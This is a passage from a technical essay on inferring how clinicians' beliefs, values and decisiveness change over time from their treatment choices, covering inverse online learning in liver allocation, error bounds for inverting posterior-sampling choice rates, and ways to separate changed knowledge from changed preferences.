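In a group like this, the average can change even if no member changes their mind. Suppose some surgeons at a centre give MELD a weight of 0.6 when they consider an offer, and the others give it 0.2. If the first group makes 80% of the decisions, the centre's average weight is 0.52. If retirements and new appointments reduce that group's share to 30%, the average falls to 0.32. Inverse online learning would represent the fall as a change in the centre's memory, although no surgeon had learned anything. The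 same could happen nationally if centres with different habits grew at different rates.

Chan and colleagues point out that their method would work for individual clinicians if the data identified them. An observer could then check whether the weights changed within one surgeon's career or only between surgeons. Until such data are available, fitting the model separately to several centres and comparing the results would help. A rule change or a widely read study would be the most likely cause if MELD's weight fell everywhere in the same year, while staff changes or local experience would be more plausible if it fell at different times.

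### Choosing the explanation first

Hüyük and colleagues warn against running the method on a dataset and then trying to "fish for and explain" whatever trends appear. They say an investigator should know beforehand when a policy changed or when behaviour might have changed, then check whether the estimates agree. They also describe their liver results as "perfectly consistent" with the events of the time. MELD's introduction meets their standard reasonably well, because its date and the tests it used make a definite prediction. Their explanation for bilirubin looks much more like the kind they warn against, since they propose it to account for a delay that the policy history doesn't predict.

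Liver allocation policy changed so often that some inferred turning points were likely to fall near a change by chance. OPTN's timeline lists six changes to the allocation rules from 2002 to 2016. Because 11 of the 20 years between 2000 and 2020 lie within a year of at least one of these changes, a turning point placed at random in that period would have a better than even chance of falling that close to a policy that might explain it.

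The 2023 formula makes a stricter test possible. Albumin became part of the score on July 13, 2023, so if the rule determines who gets a liver, albumin's weight in allocation should rise on that date and not before. An investigator could write down this prediction before looking at the newer data. If albumin's weight had started to rise years earlier, the new formula couldn't have caused that early rise, and a change in clinicians' own judgement would become a more plausible explanation.

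## How precisely beliefs can be read from choices

The methods applied to liver transplants come with no guarantee of how close the inferred beliefs are to the real ones. In October 2026 Petriconi and colleagues published such guarantees for a simpler kind of learner, who chooses partly at random among the same few options every time. They estimate her internal gap for each option, which is how much worse she thinks it is than the option she chose most often in the whole record. They use that option as the reference because an observer who sees no rewards can't know which option is best.

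In the two-drug example, the new drug is the reference. After three patients have taken it, the doctor thinks it is worth 0.375 more than the standard drug, so the standard drug's internal gap is 0.375, while its true gap is 0.5. The observer is trying to infer the doctor's estimate, not the true payoff, so the lower limit on errors that Guo and colleagues proved doesn't apply.

Petriconi and colleagues cite *Stable Thompson Sampling* (Halder, Pan and Khamaru, 2025) for the point that beliefs can differ from true payoffs. That paper addresses a narrower problem, how to put a confidence interval around each option's average result when posterior sampling made the choices. If two options are equally good, the usual intervals miss the true average too often. In 10,000 simulated runs, the share of choices going to one of two equal options was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. If one option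 is clearly best, the usual intervals become accurate as the record grows. The paper therefore supports the point only indirectly, and the doctor's first three patients illustrate it more simply.

### Turning a choice rate into a belief

As before, the doctor's chance of prescribing the new drug is Φ(mean ÷ standard deviation), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. To go backwards, the observer applies the inverse function:

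mean = standard deviation × Φ⁻¹(chance)

After three patients on the new drug, her standard deviation is 0.5 and she prescribes it 77.3% of the time. Φ⁻¹(0.773) is 0.75, so her mean is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. After 24 patients, her standard deviation is 0.2 and she prescribes it 99.2% of the time. Φ⁻¹(0.992) is about 2.40, so her mean is 0.2 × 2.40 = 0.48.

As with B-ICB, the observer can calculate the standard deviation from the choices alone, provided he knows her prior variance and the noise. If he assumed a prior variance of 4 instead of 1, he would infer 0.42 instead of 0.375 after three patients, but 0.487 instead of 0.48 after 24. When Petriconi and colleagues gave the observer a prior variance between a quarter and four times the correct one, the errors were also largest early on and generally shrank.

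If an observer assumes the wrong noise variance, he will misjudge the decision-maker's beliefs, and more data won't correct the error. The paper doesn't test this. If the noise variance were really 4 and he assumed 1, he would calculate a standard deviation of 0.2 for her belief after 24 patients, when it was actually 0.38. He would then infer about half her actual mean.

Economists use a similar inversion. According to *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2024), Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that, under standard assumptions, each set of choice probabilities corresponds to exactly one set of differences in value. With the usual random term, the difference in value between two options is the log-odds of choosing one over the other. For the doctor, that would be 1.2 after three patients and 4.8 after 24. Like NB-ICB, the log-odds formula doesn't account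 for her growing certainty, so it exaggerates the change in her opinion.

### More than two options

With several options, the chance that posterior sampling picks one of them depends on her beliefs about all of them, and no simple formula inverts it. Petriconi and colleagues use an approximation from Menet, Hübotter and colleagues (2025), in *LITE*:

chance of choosing option a = v((μ_a − κ) / σ_a)

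Here μ_a and σ_a are the mean and standard deviation of her belief about the option, and v is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1, such as Φ. The threshold κ is the same for every option and is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. When v is Φ, the formula gives the probability that an option is worth more than κ, which stands in for the value of the best option. Petriconi and colleagues define a family of learners who choose with exactly these probabilities. *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling* (O'Donoghue and Lattimore, 2021) had already proposed a learner in this family with a different v.

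The observer can invert the formula without knowing κ, because it cancels:

gap of option a = σ_ref × v⁻¹(chance of reference) − σ_a × v⁻¹(chance of a)

Suppose a learner of this kind, with v = Φ, chooses three drugs 60%, 25% and 15% of the time, and the standard deviations of her beliefs are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. The inverse function gives 0.25, −0.67 and −1.04. Weighting these by the standard deviations puts the second drug's gap from the first at 0.051 + 0.135 ≈ 0.19, and the third's at 0.051 + 0.518 ≈ 0.57. She chooses the third drug fairly often despite the larger gap because she is less sure about it. If she were as sure about it as about the others, the same 15% would imply a gap of only 0.26.

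The formula can be inaccurate for a true posterior sampler. Suppose the doctor is equally unsure about both drugs, with standard deviations of 0.5, and thinks the new one is better by 0.375. As a posterior sampler, she would prescribe the new drug 70.2% of the time, while a learner in the family would prescribe it 64.6% of the time. The observer would infer a gap of 0.53 from the 70.2%, which is 41% too large. With two drugs, he can avoid this error by using the exact formula for posterior sampling. The two formulas agree in the running example because the doctor knows the standard drug's value. Menet and colleagues justify the fixed threshold by showing that the best of many random draws varies little, but this justification is weak when there are only two draws.

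A learner may also explore more than her uncertainty warrants. Halder and colleagues recommend this to make the usual confidence intervals valid, and in one simulation they multiplied the variance of the learner's draws by about 9.7. A doctor who increased her variance by the same factor after 24 patients would prescribe the new drug 78% of the time instead of 99%. An observer who assumed she was an ordinary posterior sampler would infer that her belief had a mean of 0.15 when it was 0.48.

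### Why a settled learner reveals less

An observer has to estimate choice rates, and the same small error matters more at some points than at others. The table shows the effect of an estimate that is half a percentage point too low or too high.

| Patients treated with the new drug | True choice rate | Doctor's mean | Inferred mean if the rate is off by half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | −0.013 to 0.013 |
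| 1 | 63.8% | 0.25 | 0.241 to 0.259 |
| 3 | 77.3% | 0.375 | 0.367 to 0.383 |
| 8 | 90.9% | 0.444 | 0.434 to 0.455 |
| 24 | 99.2% | 0.48 | 0.44 to 0.55 |

As the doctor becomes more certain, the observer multiplies by a smaller standard deviation, which shrinks his error. But Φ⁻¹ also becomes steeper as the rate approaches 100%, which increases the error. Between the third patient and the twenty-fourth, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.2, while the slope of Φ⁻¹ rises from about 3 to about 45. In this example, the inferred mean is most precise after about three patients. After 24, overestimating the rate by less than one percentage point would put it at 100%, and the formula would return an infinite belief.

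Petriconi and colleagues therefore score the method only on what they call relevant rounds, in which the learner picks an option other than the reference and both options had a probability of at least γ. A higher γ keeps the observer away from the steep parts of the inverse function but leaves him fewer rounds.

Very few of the doctor's choices would be usable. If her results keep averaging 0.5, her chance of prescribing the new drug passes 80% after the fourth patient on it. With γ at 0.2, about six of her cases would fall in the usable range on average, and she would choose the standard drug in about two of them. With γ at 0.4, only the cases before her first patient on the new drug would fall in that range. An observer could also apply the formula when she picks the new drug, since the chance of the standard drug is one minus the chance of the new one, but he would still have only the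 first half-dozen cases.

### Limits on the error

Let η be the largest error in any of the estimated choice probabilities, over all options and all rounds. For a round that passes the filter, Petriconi and colleagues prove that

error in the gap ≤ (σ_ref + σ_a) × c × η

where c is the steepest slope of v⁻¹ over the range of probabilities that the filter and the estimation error allow. If v is Φ, γ is 0.2 and η is 0.02, then c is about 4.1. With both standard deviations at 0.3, the inferred gap is within 0.05 of the real one.

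They also bound the error over a whole record of T choices. They add up the errors in the relevant rounds and divide by T, and show that the result is at most

c × η × [((√2 α + 1)√G + 2α) / √T + (m + 1) / T]

Here α is the standard deviation of the noise, m is the number of times she chose something other than the reference, and G measures the most she could learn about the options from T choices. The result requires prior variances of at most 1 and γ greater than 2η.

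A low value of this bound does not necessarily mean that the inferred gaps are accurate. The total error is divided by all T choices, so the bound also falls when relevant rounds become rarer. Twenty relevant rounds with an average error of 0.5 give a score of 0.1 in a record of 100 choices and 0.01 in a record of 1,000. Petriconi and colleagues acknowledge that their own scores with eight options were low mainly because few rounds were relevant.

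A cruder argument can also give a tighter limit. No relevant round can have an error above 2cη, and there are at most m such rounds, so the score is at most 2cηm/T. With four options, 2,000 choices, 200 of them away from the reference, and noise of variance 1, the expression in square brackets is about 0.34, and the cruder argument replaces it with 0.20. The limit for single rounds is more useful for judging how far to trust a particular point on a trajectory.

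Two more quantities matter for learners outside the family. The first is ε, the largest difference between the learner's choice probabilities and those of a family member with the same history, and the second is the largest difference between their internal gaps. If the observer knows the learner's probabilities exactly, the whole-record bound still holds with ε in place of η, plus the difference in gaps. A posterior sampler with the same prior has the same gaps, so only ε matters. In the example of two equally uncertain drugs, ε was 0.056. A doctor who overreacts to a death would have different gaps, and a longer record doesn't shrink that part of the bound. An observer can't measure either quantity on real data, because that requires knowing which rewards the learner saw.

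### The simulations

Petriconi and colleagues tested the method, which they call iLITE, on simulated learners. The main tests used four options worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, with noise of variance 1. They ran each test 100 times. When the observer knew the choice probabilities exactly and the learner belonged to the family, the observer recovered the learner's gaps almost perfectly, as the algebra guarantees.

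They then had the observer estimate the probabilities. In one test, he saw 100, 200 or 500 extra choices at every round, drawn from the learner's current probabilities. In another, the learner updated her beliefs only after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, so he could count how often she picked each option between updates. The inferred gaps generally became more accurate with more choices. The theoretical guarantee for batches is conservative. With four options and twenty batches of 1,000 choices, it ensures with 95% probability that every estimated probability is within 0.064 of the true one, so γ has to be above 0.127.

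The researchers also applied the method to posterior sampling and two other randomized algorithms. Posterior sampling generally gave the smallest errors with two or four options. Using the wrong v caused some error, but the error stayed bounded. The conditions were favourable because the observer knew the exact probabilities and the researchers left out runs in which the learner strayed too far from the family. With eight options and v = Φ, this exclusion left only three runs of one algorithm.

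In the test closest to a real record, the observer estimated the learner's current probabilities from a sliding window of her last 20, 50 or 100 choices. The estimates generally improved as her probabilities settled. This method has no guarantee, because her probabilities may change within the window, and the researchers scored it only from the 101st choice of 20,000. The doctor needs about 11 cases on average to treat eight patients with the new drug, and by then her rate of prescribing it has risen from 50% to 91%. Even the 20-choice window would average most of her learning into a single estimate.

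### When every patient is different

Counting choices works if the learner faces the same options again and again with the same beliefs. But a doctor sees each patient once, and her beliefs may change after every result. To measure a rate of 77.3% with a standard error of half a point, an observer would need about 7,000 prescriptions written with the same belief. With 100 prescriptions, the standard error would be about 4 points, or 0.07 in the inferred mean. If her beliefs stopped changing after 24 patients, there would be a 44% chance that the next 100 patients all got the new drug, in which case the formula would fail.

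Real doctors write far fewer comparable prescriptions. *Physicians' prescribing preferences were a potential instrument for patients' actual prescriptions* (Davies, Gunnell and colleagues, 2013) studied first antidepressant prescriptions by 6,555 British doctors, who wrote about 21 a year each. With 21 prescriptions, the standard error would be 9 points, or 0.15 in the mean. The study used a doctor's previous prescriptions as a proxy for her current preference. A doctor whose last prescription was for paroxetine was 27.7 percentage points more likely to prescribe it to the next patient, and longer histories predicted the next prescription better. But use of paroxetine changed a lot over the period, so a longer history also mixes older opinions with newer ones.

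Another approach is to pool similar patients. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, estimated how likely clinicians were to give sepsis patients each of 25 combinations of drug doses. For the most severely ill, a neural network put an average of 43% of the probability on the wrong combinations, while a method that looked up the most similar patients put 20%. The comparison is biased towards the second method because the researchers also used similar patients to define the correct answer. Even so, 20% is far more than half a percentage point. They also found that the neural network could be overconfident, which is especially harmful here because it pushes estimates towards 0 and 1, where the inverse function is steepest.

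Pooling choices across doctors gives a larger sample but mixes different beliefs. Suppose half the doctors in a group think a new drug is worth 0 and half think it is worth 1, all with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first half prescribe it 50% of the time and the second half 98% of the time. The observer would infer a mean of 0.32 from the pooled rate of 74%, although the average belief is 0.5.

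Doctors may also change their minds about some patients and not others. *Propensity Score Estimation to Address Calendar Time-Specific Channeling in Comparative Effectiveness Research* compared prescribing before and after a US regulator warned about the metabolic risks of antipsychotics. Patients with a history of high cholesterol or high blood pressure became less likely to get olanzapine, but there was no clear shift for patients with diabetes. Even estimates of an average change can be imprecise. In *Time-varying characteristics of remdesivir-treated patients hospitalised due to COVID-19*, the average estimated probability of treatment among treated patients rose by 3 percentage points from the first period to the last (95% confidence interval 0 to 7).

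Petriconi and colleagues suggest fitting a model of how the choice probabilities change over time, so that each case helps to estimate the probabilities for cases close to it in time. B-ICB and NB-ICB already do this, and they also account for patients' features, which iLITE as published does not. An observer using either method could be more cautious about the inferred beliefs where the fitted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. To also apply the bounds, the observer would need a limit on the largest error in any fitted probability, and one unusual patient could cause an error above that limit.

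## Separating changed knowledge from changed preferences

A doctor treats a patient when p × v is greater than 0.4, where p is her estimate of the probability that the treatment will work, v is how much she values a success, and 0.4 is the burden of the treatment's pain and inconvenience on the patient. At first p is 0.3 and v is 1, so the product is 0.3 and she treats nobody. Two years later she treats everybody. She may have seen good results and raised p to 0.6. Or she may still think the treatment works 30% of the time but value a success twice as much, perhaps because she has seen more of how patients live without it. The product is 0.6 either way, so her records fit both explanations equally well, and more cases of the same kind wouldn't show which is right.

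The difference matters to anyone who wants to influence the decision-maker. If her belief about the treatment changed, a good trial showing that it works only 30% of the time should make her stop using it. If her values changed, she already accepts that figure and will keep using the treatment.

### Believed effects, values and decisiveness

Real choices vary, so an observer would normally use a soft rule:

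log-odds of treating = α × (p × v − 0.4)

As in B-ICB, α measures her decisiveness, meaning how reliably she picks the option that looks better to her, and it can change too. If α is 5, p is 0.6 and v is 1, the log-odds are 1 and she treats 73% of patients. If an observer later sees her treating 88%, with log-odds of 2, there are three simple explanations. She may have raised p to 0.8, raised v to 1.33, or doubled α to 10. Greater decisiveness only makes her choose her usual option more often, so it can't explain a change from treating a minority of patients to treating a majority.

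With several features and several outcomes, the same three factors determine every weight that an observer fits:

weight of feature j = α × Σ over outcomes i of (value of outcome i × believed effect of feature j on outcome i)

The believed effect is how much she thinks the feature adds to the treatment's effect on that outcome. A drift in any of the three can therefore make a fitted weight drift.

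Algebra does provide one restriction. Take a drug with two outcomes, relief and side effects, and three features: a constant that applies to every patient, being over 70, and having kidney disease. The doctor thinks that relief is 0.8 for everyone, with 0.2 more for patients over 70 and nothing extra for kidney disease. She thinks that side effects are 0.2 for everyone, with 0.2 more for patients over 70 and 0.4 more for kidney disease. If she values relief at 1 and side effects at −1, and α is 1, the three weights are 0.6, 0 and −0.4. If she comes to mind side effects twice as much, they become 0.4, −0.2 and −0.8. Whatever values she puts on the two outcomes, the weights satisfy

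2 × (constant) − 8 × (over 70) + 3 × (kidney disease) = 0

Now suppose the weight for patients over 70 rises from 0 to 0.3 and the other two stay the same. The left-hand side is then −2.4, so neither a change in her values nor a change in her decisiveness could have produced the new weights. She must have changed her mind about what the drug does. In general, if her believed effects are fixed and known and there are fewer outcomes than features, a change in values can move the weights only within a subspace with as many dimensions as there are outcomes.

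The restriction can rule out that only the doctor's values changed, but it can't rule out that only her beliefs did, because a doctor who came to think the side effects twice as severe would have the same weights as one who came to mind them twice as much. The observer also has to know what she believed at the start, which is a large part of what he is trying to find out.

If the analyst knows only that the decision-maker's beliefs stayed fixed, a weaker restriction still applies when she cares about a single outcome. Changes in how much she values that outcome, or in how decisively she chooses, multiply all the feature weights by the same number, so each feature's share of the total stays the same. In the liver study, the blood tests' shares did change. This rules out an allocator with fixed beliefs who cared only about survival and came to value it more, but it rules out little else, even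 if we ignore the changes in allocation rules. An allocator may think that the sickest patients should come first whatever their chances, in which case the blood tests that measure sickness matter to her directly. If she can value every feature for its own sake, the shares can change in any way even when her beliefs are fixed.

### What each method holds fixed

In B-ICB, Hüyük and colleagues separate preferences from beliefs by holding ρ_env fixed. Because ρ_env includes the decision-maker's preferences, this assumes that they never change, so all changes in her choices must come from learning and chance.

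An observer can partly check this assumption, because a Bayesian learner's beliefs should move much less late in the record than early on. After 24 patients on the new drug, the one-feature doctor prescribes the standard drug 0.8% of the time. If she kept that belief, the probability under B-ICB's model that she would prescribe the standard drug to the next five patients would be about one in 27 billion. Supposing that her earlier results were worse would make the switch less surprising, but would also make her steady use of the new drug before it harder to explain. A large late shift is therefore evidence against the model. B-ICB still returns a belief trajectory for such a doctor, so the observer has to check the fit himself, for instance by comparing it with the fit of a model in which payoffs can change.

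An early change in values would be much harder to detect. A doctor might know the drug's effects all along but come to care less about its side effects over her first dozen patients. She could go from prescribing it half the time to nearly always, and B-ICB would model the change as learning.

B-ICB also holds α fixed, so it attributes sharper choices to growing certainty. An observer can partly check this, because experience makes a doctor more certain only about the kinds of patients she has treated. In the two-feature example, the doctor's first 24 patients on the new drug might all be under 70, with results averaging 0.5. Her belief about younger patients would then have a mean of 0.48 and a variance of 1/25, but the variance of the extra benefit for older patients would still be 1. As a posterior sampler, she would prescribe the drug to 99% of younger patients and only 68% of older ones.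 If she had become more decisive in general, her choices for older patients should have sharpened too.

Inverse online learning requires the observer to name the outcome the decision-maker is trying to maximise. In the liver study of Chan and colleagues, this outcome was survival time, so every change in a centre's weights counted as a change in how much the centre thought a transplant would add to survival. Their stated assumption is only that the chance of treating rises with the perceived effect, which would allow a centre to become more or less demanding over the years. Their formula is stricter because it keeps α and the threshold β constant over time.

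Suppose a centre accepts a liver when the perceived effect is above a threshold, β, of about 0.2. With α at 10, it accepts 73% of offers with a perceived effect of 0.3. The centre then becomes more cautious, perhaps because its managers worry about deaths soon after surgery. Its threshold rises to 0.4, and it accepts only 27% of the same offers. With β fixed at 0.2, the model can fit this change only by lowering the perceived effect from 0.3 to 0.1, so it would represent a more cautious centre as a more pessimistic one. Recorded outcomes help somewhat, since a shift after a run of good or bad results looks more like learning than a shift without one, but a bad result can also frighten a doctor without changing her estimate of the risk.

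Chan and colleagues describe the study as showing how "what they find important changes" at a centre. They use the language of preferences for a quantity that their model defines as a belief about survival.

The main assumption about change in NB-ICB, the method behind the liver allocation findings, is that large steps are improbable. This is as true of values as of beliefs, so the method can't separate the two. If Hüyük and colleagues had used outcomes as the reward, with +c for survival and −c for death, a constant c would have kept how much the decision-maker cared about a death the same over the 25 years. That kind of assumption could have separated knowledge from values. They had good reasons for leaving it out, but without it the trends could reflect changes in either.

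In the simulations, NB-ICB's errors measure how accurately it recovered the weights, but they don't show whether a change in weights reflects changed knowledge or changed preferences. The regressing learner, for example, returns to equal weights in the second half of the record, and one setting controls how much "knowledge" it retains. But the investigators wrote its path directly as a series of weights, and a doctor who changed her priorities and then changed them back could have followed the same path.

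### From priorities to knowledge

While revising the paper, Hüyük and colleagues also changed their description of what shifts in clinicians' minds. Clinicians adjust their priorities in the 2021 abstract, but "fine-tune their knowledge over time" in the abstract of the June 2022 version. The change isn't complete, since the 2022 abstract still opens with the importance of understanding a decision-maker's "priorities", and the experiments section describes the equal-weights baseline as assuming that all "preferences" are uniform.

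"Knowledge" is the better word for B-ICB, where the payoffs are fixed and the decision-maker learns about them. It is harder to justify for the liver findings. MELD made severity count for more than waiting time, based partly on evidence about who was likely to die and partly on a judgement about who ought to come first. "Priorities" covers both. "Knowledge" also suggests that later choices are better informed than earlier ones, which NB-ICB cannot show.

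### How far assumptions can go

Economists have long known that observed choices may fit many different combinations of preferences and expectations, a point Manski (2004) makes in *Measuring Expectations*. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming particular expectations. The economists who studied prescribing, for example, assumed that doctors' priors were right on average. Manski argues that it would be better to ask people for their subjective probabilities, which researchers could then use to check their assumptions or do without some of them.

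A more radical objection to any method that infers motives from behaviour is that opposite motives can produce the same choices. A doctor who gives every patient a drug may want her patients to recover and think that the drug helps. Or she may want them to stay ill and think that it harms them. Or she may want them to stay ill, think that the drug helps, and always choose the option she likes least. Compared with the first explanation, each of the other two reverses two signs in the formula for the weights, so the product and the probability of every choice stay the same. A longer record wouldn't decide between them. Preferring the simplest explanation wouldn't help much either, because reversing two signs hardly makes a model more complicated.

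Modest assumptions are enough to exclude such cases. An observer doesn't need a prescription record to know that doctors generally want their patients to get better and usually choose what they think is best for them. These assumptions fix the signs but don't determine whether p or v doubled in the opening example. A further assumption can narrow the possibilities without fixing either number exactly.

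Suppose the observer assumes that the doctor's v, which was 1 at the start, has changed by no more than 20% in either direction. The product is now 0.6, so p must lie between 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. It was 0.3 before, so she must have become more optimistic about the treatment, although the size of the change is uncertain. This conclusion holds as long as v has less than doubled. That seems a safe assumption over a few months in most branches of medicine, but it is much less safe over 25 years of transplantation, with different people making the decisions.

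### Comparing outcomes with the treatment hidden

Researchers can collect another kind of data instead of making a stronger assumption. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians see two outcome profiles, such as longer survival with severe nausea and shorter survival without it, and say which is better without knowing which treatment produced either. Their beliefs about the treatments therefore shouldn't affect their answers, whereas a prescription depends on both beliefs and values.

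The clinicians also see a few facts about the patient, because the right trade-off may depend on who the patient is. They don't see the whole file. Some features affect how well a treatment works but have no bearing on how to weigh its outcomes, and the investigators leave those out of the comparison. The result is a preference rule,

w(y₁ | y₀, patient summary) = probability that a clinician prefers outcome profile y₁ to y₀

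An observer could study change by repeating the comparisons after some years. Suppose 70% of clinicians preferred longer survival with nausea both times, but prescriptions of the drug doubled. A change in how clinicians weigh nausea against survival would be unlikely to explain the increase. Changes in their beliefs, their decisiveness or outside rules would be more likely explanations.

The rule describes an average clinician, so it could also change because different people answered the second time. An observer interested in one doctor would have to question that doctor on both occasions. Hiding the treatment may not always work. A profile with hair loss and vomiting would make many doctors think of chemotherapy, and their opinion of it might then affect their answers.

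Answers also depend on how the question is asked. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates a person's underlying commitments from the response process that turns them into answers. Earlier psychological research suggests that the weights people give to competing considerations may vary with the format of the question. So if the answers change, the commitments, the response process, or both may have changed. The doctor example has the same ambiguity, because decisiveness is part of the response process. An observer can reduce the problem by using the same questions in the same format each time, but that won't help if the doctors have started to approach such questions differently.

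### Asking for beliefs

An observer could also measure p. Suppose the doctor in the opening example said at the start that the treatment worked 30% of the time, and two years later said 35%. The product went from 0.3 to 0.6, so v would have risen from 1 to 0.6/0.35, or about 1.7. On a logarithmic scale, belief would account for 22% of the change and values for the rest.

This calculation is only as good as her answers. People may not act on the beliefs they state, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) derives a test for that. The paper is about language models, but the mathematics would apply to a doctor who chooses whatever has the highest expected utility given her belief, possibly with some randomness. Let B be her stated belief about a fact θ, such as whether a patient has a bacterial infection, and let A be her action. If B is the belief she acts on, then

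P(A | B, θ) = P(A | B)

In other words, once the observer knows what she believed, the truth about the patient shouldn't help him predict what she did.

Suppose a doctor gave antibiotics to half of the patients for whom she stated a 60% chance of infection. If tests later show an infection in 75% of the treated patients and 45% of the untreated ones, she was evidently acting on something that her stated figure left out. If infection risk affected her choices only through that figure, no utility function or amount of random choice could explain the difference. The observer can therefore run the test without knowing her values, which makes it well suited to separating beliefs from values.

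Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A doctor who tossed a coin for each patient would pass no matter what beliefs she reported. A doctor who acted on her stated beliefs could also fail if her values depended on the patient, for example if she underestimated infections in older patients and was also readier to treat them at any given probability. The test also needs a fact that the observer can check in both treated and untreated patients. He can check a diagnosis in both groups, but he can't check whether patients who never took a drug would have responded to it. Beliefs about a drug's effects are therefore harder to validate than beliefs about a diagnosis.

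Asking people about their beliefs can also change their decisions. A doctor who is paid for accurate forecasts of her patients' results has a reason to choose the drug whose results are easier to forecast. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) studies ways of asking about beliefs without affecting the decision. It mostly considers questions answered with a single number, because asking for a full probability distribution becomes impractical with more than a few possible states. Its model assumes that the researcher observes the person's action, the true state and the utility function, and that the action doesn't directly affect the state. Laboratory experiments usually meet these conditions, but prescribing doesn't, because a treatment is supposed to affect the patient and the observer still has to infer the utility function.

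An observer can also ask doctors what they would do. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) shows how answers to hypothetical questions can help to interpret real choices. Suppose the observer wants to know how much reading a favourable trial changed doctors' prescribing. Doctors who already favour the drug are more likely to read the trial and would have prescribed more of it anyway. So before the trial comes out, the observer asks every doctor how likely they would be to prescribe the drug in various circumstances, and later compares readers with non-readers who gave the same answers.

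| Doctors | Share of readers | Share of non-readers | Prescribing rate, readers | Prescribing rate, non-readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 80% | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| Sceptics | 20% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 72% | 28% |

In these invented figures, doctors who read the trial prescribe the drug 44 percentage points more often than those who didn't, but the difference is only 20 points within each group, enthusiasts and other doctors alike. The estimated effect of reading the trial is the average of these two differences, 20 points. The other 24 points come from differences between readers and non-readers that existed before anyone read the trial.

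The hypothetical answers don't have to be accurate. Doctors may all exaggerate how much they would prescribe, as long as their answers depend on the same hidden attitudes as their real choices and contain enough information to reveal those attitudes. But the answers and the choices must come from the same doctors. If the answers come from a survey and the prescriptions from a separate database, the method gives only a range of possible effects. It therefore can't give a precise answer for most historical records, including 25 years of liver allocation, because nobody can now ask what surgeons would have done in 1998.

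### Trial results with a date

Old records contain some events that help separate changed knowledge from changed preferences. For example, a clinical trial is published on a known date and gives doctors information about a drug's effects. If nothing else changed then, a shift in prescribing soon afterwards probably reflects new knowledge. The observer can also work out roughly how large the shift should be.

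After 24 patients on the new drug, the one-feature doctor's belief has mean 0.48 and precision 25. A trial then reports results as informative as 400 of her own patients, and by her standards they show no net benefit. Bayes' rule gives her a new mean of (25 × 0.48 + 400 × 0) / 425 = 0.028 and a standard deviation of about 0.049. Her chance of prescribing the new drug should fall from 99% to 72%. If it fell to 20%, the trial's effect on her belief couldn't explain the whole change. If it hardly fell, she may not have read or trusted the trial, so the observer shouldn't conclude that her values offset the news.

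Differences across patients provide more evidence, because news about a particular harm should mostly affect prescribing for the patients at greatest risk of it. The response to the US warning about antipsychotics only partly fits this prediction. Olanzapine prescribing shifted for some patients at metabolic risk, but not clearly for those with diabetes.

A warning can also change a doctor's values, or at least the penalties she expects. She may worry more about being sued once an official body has named a risk, even if she already knew about it. This objection applies less to trial results that reveal a benefit.

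### A second decision

An observer can also look in the same records for another decision that depends on the same values but not on the belief in question. For example, the doctor whose treatment rate rose from 73% to 88% has patients who sometimes need a second, older treatment with the same intended outcome and the same cost of 0.4. Everyone has known for decades that it works 35% of the time. The three explanations for the rise make different predictions about how often she uses this older treatment.

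| What changed | New treatment | Older treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 73% | 44% |
| Belief about the new treatment, from 0.6 to 0.8 | 88% | 44% |
| Value of a success, from 1 to 1.33 | 88% | 58% |
| Decisiveness, from 5 to 10 | 88% | 38% |

If she has learned something about the new treatment, her use of the older one shouldn't change. If she values success more, she should use both more. If she has only become more decisive, she should use the older treatment less, because it was already the slightly worse option. A rise in its use from 44% to 58% would be about twice its standard error if the observer had 100 decisions about the older treatment before the change and 100 after. A six-point fall would need several hundred decisions before and several hundred after to reach twice its standard error.

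The comparison works only if she brings the same values and decisiveness to both decisions and what she has learned affects only one of them. If one treatment can replace the other, a better opinion of the new one would reduce her use of the older one, and the observer could mistake this for greater decisiveness. He should therefore use patients who are eligible for only one of the two treatments.

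Choudhry's study of doctors whose patients bled on warfarin used the doctors' prescribing of ACE inhibitors as a comparison. That comparison doesn't show whether the doctors raised their estimate of warfarin's risk or came to dread bleeding more, because bleeding isn't a usual concern with ACE inhibitors. A drug with a familiar bleeding risk, such as aspirin, would be a better comparison. If the doctors came to dread bleeding more, they should have prescribed less aspirin too, even to patients who didn't need warfarin.
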